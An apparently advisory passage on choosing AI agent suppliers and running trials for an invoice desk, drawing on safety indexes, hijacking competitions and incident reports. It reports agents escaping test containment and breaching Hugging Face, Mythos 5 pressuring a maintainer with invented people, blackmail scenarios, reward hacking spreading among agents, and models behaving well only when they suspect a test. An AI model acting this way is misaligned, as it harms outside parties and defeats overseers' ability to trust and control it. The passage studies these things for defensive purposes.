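The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read company documents, research papers, benchmark results and survey answers, then gave each company a letter grade in each area. They judged against absolute standards and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. The scores below use the American scale, on which a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The year-old figures come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which did not cover Alibaba or Mistral.

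| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | 0.87 | – | C- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 | F | D |
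| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | F |

The three frontier labs are clearly ahead, although they have also weakened earlier pledges. Among the followers, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth since the winter edition, and over the year Z.ai's score has risen about as much as Meta's. Small changes mean little, because the institute used a different set of indicators in 2025.

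The overall grade is also a poor guide for the invoice desk because it includes existential safety, which is about keeping control of far more powerful systems. No company got more than a D+ in that area. The grade for current harms is closer to what a buyer needs. On that grade, Z.ai and Alibaba come just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and well above Meta.

Among the Chinese companies, the Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some working arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with better benchmark results than the institute's reviewers expected. But it says neither company has published a safety framework, a document setting out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

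A company can lose marks for not answering the survey as well as for poor safety practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the four companies with the lowest scores, did not answer it. The institute has campaigned for years for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. A panel with other priorities might have weighted the areas differently.

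Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, because the firms that use them decide which controls to add. That is a fair objection about those controls, but it doesn't excuse weak training, and the reviewers also told Mistral to improve its safety benchmark results. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

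*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers products instead of companies. It records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, drawn from public documents up to the end of 2025 and not from testing. The documents for 15 of the agents refer to a safety framework. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, one has a documented safety framework.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. If 15 of the 30 agents were picked at random to have frameworks, a group of five agents would include one or none of them about one time in six. The agents also aren't independent, since five of the 30 belong to OpenAI. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from a confirmed absence, and they warn that Chinese companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but received substantive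 comments on only four of the 30 entries.

The agent index lists Z.ai as the only Chinese company with a published safety framework, but the safety index lists it as having none. The agent index includes broader documents on safety and trust, while the safety index's reviewers wanted a full framework for severe risks. A buyer should read the document itself before crediting a lab with a framework.

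The agent index is more useful for showing how little safety evidence suppliers publish. Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. They found information in all eight safety categories for Anthropic's Claude Code, but in only one for Moonshot's agent.

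### How the models behave in tests

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common technique to get around refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

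These differences are much larger than the gap in ability. In software engineering and cyber work, where that gap was widest, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI's national interest matters more here than in its later capability tests, because the announcement included a statement from the US Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The models tested are also more than a year old.

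Official tests of Moonshot's models provide less evidence about safeguards. CAISI examined Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 for capability and censorship, but did not report on agent hijacking. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. They had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure full ability, so the tests did not compare companies' safeguards. The tests also concerned customers asking for harmful help, rather than the hijacking of an agent that handles invoices.

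The largest comparison of hijacking covers both frontier labs and followers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

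A frontier lab's model had the worst result, and the rates for two leading companies' models differed by a factor of 17. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the older of the two, which may partly explain the gap. Across all 13 models, ability and resistance to hijacking were only weakly related. A firm should expect lower rates from ordinary criminals, because the attackers in the test could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Employees of several of the tested companies, including Anthropic, helped write the paper, but the attackers did not know which model they were attacking.

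CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A lab that tests its agent only with attacks that worked on weak models can therefore report a very low failure rate even if the agent is not secure.

Agarwal's audit shows that models' rankings can depend heavily on the test, so a buyer who saw only one result could misjudge how the models would do on another. In the blackmail scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro misbehaved in 98% of runs, OpenAI's old GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In a test of whether users could talk the models out of refusing, DeepSeek V4 Pro did best of the four models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst.

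### Failures at the frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got past the controls that should have kept them offline, shared discoveries through an unauthorised channel, and broke into other systems to look for answers to the test. They entered OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which led to the shutdown that month. They also entered Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

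The filters and monitoring that protect OpenAI's commercial products were not running in these tests. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's normal agent software and standing instructions could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, but it published enough about its own mistakes to make the account believable.

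Later that month the UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44.

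In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other providers' models. A sales demonstration in which a model explains why fraud is wrong is therefore poor evidence of how the model will act.

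Anthropic found four further incidents in tests where an evaluation partner had connected Claude to the internet by mistake. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a following lab's model, got onto the public internet while an American start-up was testing it, and that people disagreed about whether the model or the test set-up was at fault.

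These results show that trained behaviour can fail when the other layers are missing, even in the most capable models, but they don't mean that a frontier lab's commercial service is as risky as its experiments. A firm that downloads weights starts without those layers, although an agent paying invoices has far less reason to break rules than one given a nearly impossible hacking task. The hundredfold reduction is encouraging for such a firm because it came from agent software and written instructions, which the firm can supply itself.

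The evidence on the safety index closed on 3 June, before either incident. OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades therefore take no account of them.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a different lesson, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that no company can solve AI safety in secret and that it will have to be solved in the open. His company's business depends on open models, but the argument has some merit. Anyone can download a model's weights and test the exact version they will use as often as they like, and Agarwal published all his logs so that others could check them. Outsiders still have to do the testing, though. For Kimi K3, a small auditor examined how the model behaves with and without its filter.

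### Lag or company policy

A planner could skip much of this checking if lag predicted safeguards well. Eight of the nine companies in the safety index also appear in the earlier table of lags on Epoch's index. Ranking them by largest lag and by safety score gives a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean identical orders. Most of this correlation comes from the three frontier labs, which are at the top of both lists.

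Among the other five companies the correlation is zero, because Meta had the longest lag and the best safety score. Without Meta, the remaining four are in the same order on both lists. Meta had also largely caught up by the time the reviewers gathered their evidence, since it released Muse Spark in April. Five companies are too few to settle the question, and heavy investment may improve both a company's models and its safety work.

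The test results separate the two explanations better. OpenAI's standing instructions and agent software changed one failure rate more than a hundredfold, and switching from Moonshot's service to the unfiltered weights changed another five- or sixfold. In both cases the model, and therefore its lag, stayed the same. Two frontier labs' models differed by a factor of 17 in the hijacking competition. Company decisions about training and protection can therefore matter more than a few months of lag.

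Published policy is only a rough sign of those decisions. Anthropic has the best safety grade and had the lowest hijacking rate, but Google DeepMind has the third-best grade and had the highest rate. A planner who has to judge a lab quickly should give more weight to its record of testing and fixing problems than to its lag, and the most weight to tests of the particular model in the set-up the firm will use.

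### What a weaker model costs

The number of harmful actions that get through is

failures = tasks × hostile share × obedience rate × (1 − share that review stops).

Suppose the desk handles 10,000 tasks, and 100 of them (1%) contain hostile instructions. One model follows 30% of these instructions and another follows 3%. A person reviews the agents' actions and stops 80% of the bad ones.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
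|---|---|---|
| Hostile tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Instructions the agent obeys | 30 | 3 |
| Stopped by review | 24 | 2.4 |
| Failures that remain | 6 | 0.6 |

If the failures are independent, the firm with the weaker model is almost certain to have at least one, while the firm with the stronger model has about a 45% chance. To reduce the weaker model's expected failures to 0.6, the reviewer would have to stop 98% of the bad actions instead of 80%, and few people check thousands of routine payments that carefully.

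In the budgeted version of the desk, the Friday review comes too late to prevent failures, and the comparison is 30 failures against 3. A weak model may be acceptable when a clerk approves each payment but unacceptable in the arrangement the trial is meant to test.

Two of the assumptions are probably too optimistic. A criminal who finds wording that works will send it again, so failures tend to come in groups. The 80% figure also assumes that the reviewer can see what happened. Dziemian and colleagues counted only attacks that left no trace in the agent's final answer, so a clerk who reads only the agent's summary would miss them. To catch them, the clerk has to see the original invoice and the payment side by side.

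Some controls work even if no one notices anything wrong. The wholesaler could require a phone call to a known number before changing a supplier's bank details, and the payment system could reject transfers to new accounts until someone has made the call. If such a rule blocked nine in ten of the weaker model's actions on hostile instructions, three would reach the reviewer, the same number as with the stronger model on its own. The rule would add little work, because suppliers seldom change banks.

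### Evidence to ask for

The wholesaler can make the same six requests of any supplier. When it runs the model weights itself, it has to produce much of the evidence.

| Item | Evidence from the supplier | If the firm runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-specific tests | Hijacking rates with tools switched on, the number of attempts and the exact set-up | Repeat the tests on its own installation |
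| Outside evaluation | The tester's name, the version tested and the full results | Find a test of the weights without the developer's filter |
| Logs | A record of every action, and a way to stop a single agent | Build both, and name the person who reads the log |
| Updates | Fixed versions, notice of changes and new test results after each one | Record the exact version, and watch for fixes |
| Incident reports | Dates, causes and remedies, and a duty to tell customers | Follow public reports, and keep its own |
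| Liability | A contract stating who pays for which losses, up to what sum | Assume that the firm pays, and limit what it can lose |

A low failure rate in agent-specific tests is convincing only if the tests were run enough times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no failures in 100 runs of Agarwal's blackmail scenario, but its true failure rate could still be up to 3.6%. A thousand runs without a failure would bring that upper limit below 0.4%. Testers should also keep changing the attacks because, as CAISI warns, a system that handles known attacks may still fail against new ones.

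Judging an outside evaluation requires its method and results, not just the tester's name. Staufer and colleagues describe how the software company HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into its agents but published neither the method nor the results. It also helps to know whether the provider's filters were on during the test, since that can change the results severalfold.

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once, so stopping one agent over a suspicious invoice would halt every payment. Someone also has to act on the alarms. According to Axios, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that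 the alarm is false. The wholesaler could adopt the same rule for payments.

An update that improves one behaviour can worsen another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the open-weight model from the American start-up Reflection, describes training the model on tasks that required it to ask users for missing information. The model then began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation, and the developers had to add penalties to stop it. A firm should therefore repeat its safety tests after every update, even if the supplier calls it minor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further and argues for staged release, live monitoring and regular renewal of permission to operate, because some of Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only in use.

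A supplier may have no reported incidents because it hasn't looked for any. The agent index lists eight agents with known incidents or security concerns, including Claude Code, the best documented of all. Even OpenAI had no formal policy this autumn for reporting serious incidents to the public, according to its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

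Public registers help, but a buyer should also check the original report. According to the AI-written summary in the OECD's entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), no agents left OpenAI's network. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of agents running code on Hugging Face's servers.

**Liability.** One company may train an agent's model, another may build the agent software, and the customer may set its permissions. Staufer and colleagues point out that the builder can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Without a contract that divides the losses, each can blame the others. Open-weight models often come under standard software licences that disclaim all warranties, so a wholesaler that downloads one should expect to bear the whole loss if its agent pays a criminal. The wholesaler can ask its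 insurer whether its policy covers payments that an agent makes.

The wholesaler can still consider a following lab's model if the supplier's documentation is incomplete, because it can run hijacking tests itself or pay someone else to run them. A missing log, or having no way to stop an agent, is a reason not to start. If the test results are poor or the wholesaler can't afford the tests, it can still use the model with a clerk approving every payment, and not let the agents control the budget until the results improve.

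## Designing the trial and reading its results

Once a model and its supplier pass the safeguard checks, the firm can design the trial. It first writes down the arrangement, decides what the model must be able to do, and picks tasks where errors can be undone. It then runs the arrangement in simulation and moves to live work with narrow permissions, which it widens if the results are good.

### Writing the arrangement down

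Two managers can agree to try "agents with a budget and light supervision" and have quite different trials in mind. A one-page record settles the details and lets another firm repeat the trial. For an invoice desk, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Match, schedule and pay invoices from 80 regular suppliers |
| Authority | Pay up to $500 per invoice and email suppliers with questions, but never change bank details |
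| Budget | $5,000 of payments and $60 of model use a day |
| Review | The finance manager checks all payments over $300 and a random tenth of the rest before the bank sends them |
| Stopping conditions | Stop at once if an agent tries to pay an unknown account. Pause if more than three in 100 randomly checked payments are wrong |
| Person responsible | The finance manager |

The rule for pausing needs its own calculation, because a few bad payments can turn up by chance. A check of 100 payments will pause the trial about 14% of the time if the agents' true error rate is 2%, and about 96% of the time if it is 8%.

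The firm should also fix the main outcome, the number of tasks and the method of analysis before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to pick whichever measure looks best. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) set all three in advance for 17 experiments on teams of agents, along with a predicted range for each result.

The required capability should be specific to the work, because a general index can rank two models in the wrong order for a particular job. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on the software version. For the desk, a requirement such as "keeps to a cash limit for five days while suppliers send corrections" is more useful than an index score.

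Tasks that staff do often are good for a trial, because there are enough of them to measure and everyone knows what a good result looks like. To track whether AI can do people's jobs, Epoch AI recommends choosing tasks they do regularly and repeating the test as models improve.

If an agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier can credit the second payment against next month's bill, but the firm will rarely recover money sent to a criminal's account. The firm could therefore start by letting the agent pay only suppliers that the firm has paid for at least a year, and have the bank hold each day's payments until late afternoon so that the manager can cancel them.

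### Whether the lagging model is good enough

A model that gets nearly every step right can still fail most long tasks. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent, a model with 99% reliability per step completes it about 61% of the time. A model with 97% reliability per step completes it about 22% of the time.

These figures improve a great deal if somebody catches and repairs errors before they do damage. If e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors repaired in time, and n is the number of steps, then

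chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n.

| Share of errors repaired | Success at 99% per step | Success at 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 22% |
| Half | 78% | 47% |
| Nine in ten | 95% | 86% |

A weaker model with good checks can beat a stronger one without them, provided mistakes show up quickly, as when an invoice total doesn't match the purchase order.

In real work, some wrong steps do no harm, while one early misunderstanding can spoil everything that follows. The firm should therefore judge the model on whole tasks and use the step-by-step figures to decide where to put checks.

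A firm also shouldn't accept a follower's model just because a test found no significant difference from a frontier model, since small tests seldom detect one. It should check whether the model's error rate is low enough for the job. If the model makes 12 errors in 590 tasks, or 2%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.5%. The model passes if the firm can accept a 4% error rate, but hasn't yet passed if the limit is 3%.

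Epoch AI's tests on its own work show how a model can score well and still fail. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results against the requirements it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it. The requirements the models met may also have been the easier ones, so 65% doesn't mean that they did 65% of the work.

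The November round had a similar outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index. A high score on that index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a firm's office work.

A handful of tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general, but other firms can easily copy the method and use it to find tasks they can hand over to AI now. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

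### From simulation to live work

In simulation, agents work in copies of the firm's systems. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a test of this kind that covers finance and five other business functions. Each agent gets its own customer records, inbox and calendar. Software checks whether these end up in the right state, so an agent can't pass by writing a convincing report. The method is a better guide than the rankings, because Zapier sells automation software and may have a commercial interest in the results.

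The simulation should include duplicate and forged invoices, a supplier who replies a week late, and a payment system that fails halfway through. Even then, it can't show how real suppliers will react to an agent. In the next stage, the agents see live invoices and propose payments while the clerk does the job as usual. The firm compares the agents' proposals with the clerk's decisions and loses no money if a proposal is wrong.

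The agents get the narrow permissions in the written record only after this. The firm should widen one permission at a time. If it raises the payment limit and halves the share of payments it checks in the same week, it won't know which change caused a rise in errors. After a pause, the agents go back to their previous limits.

### How many tasks the trial needs

Telling a 5% error rate from a 2% one takes more tasks than most managers expect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of tasks in each group is roughly

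n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. With 5% and 2%, the formula gives 585, and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so the firm should plan for about 590 tasks in each group. At 300 invoices a week, two groups take about four weeks. Telling 5% from 4% would take about 6,700 tasks in each group, or nearly a year.

Live trials often need more tasks because errors cluster. If one supplier uses a confusing invoice format, an agent may get all of its invoices wrong. The firm can allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of invoices per supplier and ρ measures how alike the errors are on invoices from the same supplier. With ten invoices per supplier and a ρ of 0.05, a sample of 590 tasks becomes about 860.

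A sample of 590 tasks gives little information about rare disasters. An error that happens once in 1,000 tasks has a 55% chance of not appearing in the sample. The firm needs payment limits to protect it against errors that the trial is too small to detect.

The firm should check for harm every day but judge the benefits only at the end of the trial. If it tests for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as it finds one, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

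### Separating the arrangement from the model

Results often improve after a firm changes both its model and the way it arranges its agents, but the firm then can't tell which change helped. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate on real freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. The newer models also had stronger agent software, which, according to the technology news site The Decoder, included a second agent that criticised the first one's work like a demanding client. The model clearly mattered, since Claude Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%), but we can't tell from these figures how much of the overall rise came from the software.

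The remedy is to cross two arrangements with two models, one from a frontier lab and one from a follower, and run all four combinations on the same kind of task. Here are some invented error rates from 600 tasks in each group:

| | Clerk approves every payment | Agents manage the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Follower's model | 2.5% | 6.0% |

Giving the agents the budget raises the error rate by 3.5 percentage points with the follower's model, but by only half a point with the frontier model. A firm that tested only the follower's model might reject this arrangement even though it would work well a few months later.

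If a firm tried the cautious version with a follower's model in spring and the bolder version with a frontier model in autumn, it would see 2.5% both times. It might conclude that the arrangement makes no difference, because the better model had offset the extra errors caused by the bolder version.

The difference between the two effects is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the evidence is only just strong enough. Because this comparison uses four uncertain numbers instead of two, a trial would need nearly 1,100 tasks in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller firm can test all four combinations in simulation on the same old invoices, then take only the most promising one into live work.

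A frontier model and a follower's model differ in more than age, because different companies trained them. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by testing a single agent and teams of three sizes with three OpenAI models of different ability. A firm could add to its trial an older model from the frontier lab that is about as capable as the follower's. If the older model and the follower's model give different results, the cause is probably something other than the lag.

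### When teams of agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger crossed comparison. It is the Google study behind the 80% gain for coordinated teams that Fortune reported. The study combined five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, for a total of 180 experiments. An update added two more sets of tasks and brought the total to 260.

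The arrangements were a single agent, agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of the last two. All had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget. The table shows average success rates, with the change relative to a single agent in brackets.

| Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (+81%) | +57% |
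| Web research | 32% | 35% (+9%) | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | 66% (+6%) | −11% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% (−2%) | 44% (−15%) |
| Command-line work | 34% | 35% (+2%) | 28% (−19%) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (−39%) | 17% (−70%) |

Across these tasks, teams of agents on average did no better than single agents. They helped most in financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings. They did worst in planning, where each step depends on the one before, so dividing the work only added messages.

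An invoice desk has some of both, since agents can read separate invoices at the same time but all payments draw on the same cash. The study's office tasks are probably the closest match, and the choice of arrangement made little difference in those tasks.

The study also reports that agents working separately amplified errors by a factor of 17, compared with a factor of 4 under a coordinator. Those figures are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' logs. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

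Kim and colleagues used their results to predict the best arrangement for combinations they had held back, and were right 87% of the time. Predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task was much harder. The two added sets had only 20 tasks per combination, so each success rate in them is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. A firm can use the study to choose which arrangements to test, but it still has to measure the error rates itself.

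### Measuring more than output

A new way of using AI agents can produce more work without improving the business. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested this with 2,234 people who had 40 minutes to write advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned each person to work with another person or an AI agent. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but only a person could submit a finished ad.

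People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people paired with another person. The human pairs still made about a third more ads in total, because they had two workers. The agent replaced part of a colleague's output, presumably at a much lower cost. The experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent added to what one person would have done.

Independent raters scored the AI teams' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. The AI teams' ads were also more similar to one another. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. The two groups' ads did equally well on clicks, cost per click and time spent reading the report.

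There was a large gain in the number of ads but none in clicks per ad, and a firm needs both results to decide whether the agent is worth its cost. A trial at the invoice desk would likewise count late fees, supplier complaints and discounts as well as payments per hour.

The agent ran on GPT-4o in October 2024, so newer models may not have its weakness with images. But with any model, output can rise without improving business results.

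### When agents copy each other's shortcuts

Testing agents one at a time can miss problems that appear only in a team. Vaid studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each working session as a new agent in each round.

Every agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

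Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told the team that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

In the later rounds, agents could read their teammates' earlier code. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them in the shared record cheated anyway. They could still learn from the record how to get past the faulty test.

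The effect of a warning depended on when and where it was posted. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat before the system had labelled the cheat, 20% of agents still cheated, compared with 82% when the same message came after the system had accepted the cheat. A note in the shared record instead of the chat had almost no effect.

Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents. On the first problem, 30% of the agents were cheating three rounds after the first cheat appeared, but on the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The spread of cheating therefore depends heavily on the task. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and most used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

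An invoice desk could have the same weakness if its software marks an invoice as "matched" whenever the totals agree. One agent might alter a quantity to make the totals agree, and other agents could copy the entry. The firm can reduce this risk with a hidden check, such as comparing the quantity with the warehouse's delivery record before accepting the match. It should also give agents a channel for warnings that other agents will read.

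Starting each job with a fresh agent may also reduce cheating. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Copying also complicates the trial. If both arrangements use one shared record, a bad habit from one can spread to the other and make the two look alike. The firm should give each arrangement its own record and divide the work by supplier, so that no supplier deals with both.

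### What carries over to a stronger model

By the time a trial with a lagging model ends, the firm may be about to switch to a better one. Whether the results still apply depends mostly on what caused them.

Results that depend on the firm's own rules and systems should carry over best to stronger models. For example, if nobody in the trial can trace a disputed payment because the log doesn't record which agent approved it, switching to a stronger model won't fix the log. Nor will it change who may approve a new supplier, whether the bank accepts an agent's instructions, or who answers the phone when a supplier complains.

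Deciding who has the authority to approve a payment is separate from deciding who should check it first. The best order of checking depends on error rates and can reverse when the model improves, as it did for the clerk and the agent in the earlier calculation.

The amount of review needed is much less likely to carry over. A lagging model will usually make more mistakes from lack of skill than a stronger one, so a firm that keeps the old level of checking may waste its clerk's time. The clerk may also become less attentive, since someone who finds one error in 300 payments instead of 15 will probably start to skim. Ju and Aral cite earlier research in which people put in less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. The firm can test the clerk's attention by adding a few known errors to the queue and stopping them before any money moves.

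The value of using a team of agents can also change with the model. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If a follower's model manages 35% alone and a frontier model manages 60%, a firm that runs its trial on the follower's model could choose a team that the frontier model doesn't need. The threshold doesn't always hold, since debating teams did slightly better on office tasks where single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that preferences among arrangements stayed consistent on newer frontier models, which is some evidence that a ranking of arrangements can hold even when the size of the gain changes.

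Measurements of speed and cost also go out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Misconduct is the hardest to predict, because it doesn't rise or fall steadily with ability. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated, as did 86% of those on the much older GPT-4.1 and 58% of those on GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

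Hu and colleagues also noted that a model may copy few cheats because it can't carry them out. This is a serious problem for trials with lagging models. If a weak model's agents never collude to hide a bad payment, they may be honest, or they may lack the skill. The result gives some reassurance about a stronger model only if the agents were honest.

Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests. A weaker model may treat a simulated supplier as real, so its behaviour in the simulation is a fair sample of its behaviour at work. A stronger one might notice that the supplier's website doesn't exist and behave well only because it suspects a test. Its good conduct in the simulation would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves at work. Live work with narrow permissions is better evidence, since the agents' surroundings are real.

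Before upgrading, a firm can get some idea of whether its results will carry over to a newer model by running the same arrangement on three or four models of different ages. If the extra errors from a looser arrangement fall steadily from the oldest model to the newest, the firm can expect a further fall. If cheating goes up and down from model to model, the firm shouldn't extrapolate to the next one. After any upgrade, it should repeat the simulation with the new model and start live work under the original narrow limits. It can keep the same approval rules and logs.

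### Signs of a misleading trial

A report should state how many tasks were eligible, how the firm chose among them and how many it dropped. Vaid drew the 20 problems for the first experiment at random and kept a record of the draw. The network experiment used two problems, and anyone who saw only one of them would have concluded either that cheating spreads easily or that it doesn't spread at all. Exclusions matter as much as task selection. Ju and Aral left out 83 human pairs, 14% of the total, because one partner had not finished. They disclosed this, but a firm deciding between colleagues and agents would want to count the times a colleague didn't finish.

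The trial report should give accuracy before and after human correction, along with the time people spent correcting. Suppose a desk reports 99% accuracy, but the clerk quietly corrected 30 of the week's 300 invoices first. The agents' own accuracy was at most 89%, and at six minutes a correction, the clerk spent three hours fixing invoices.

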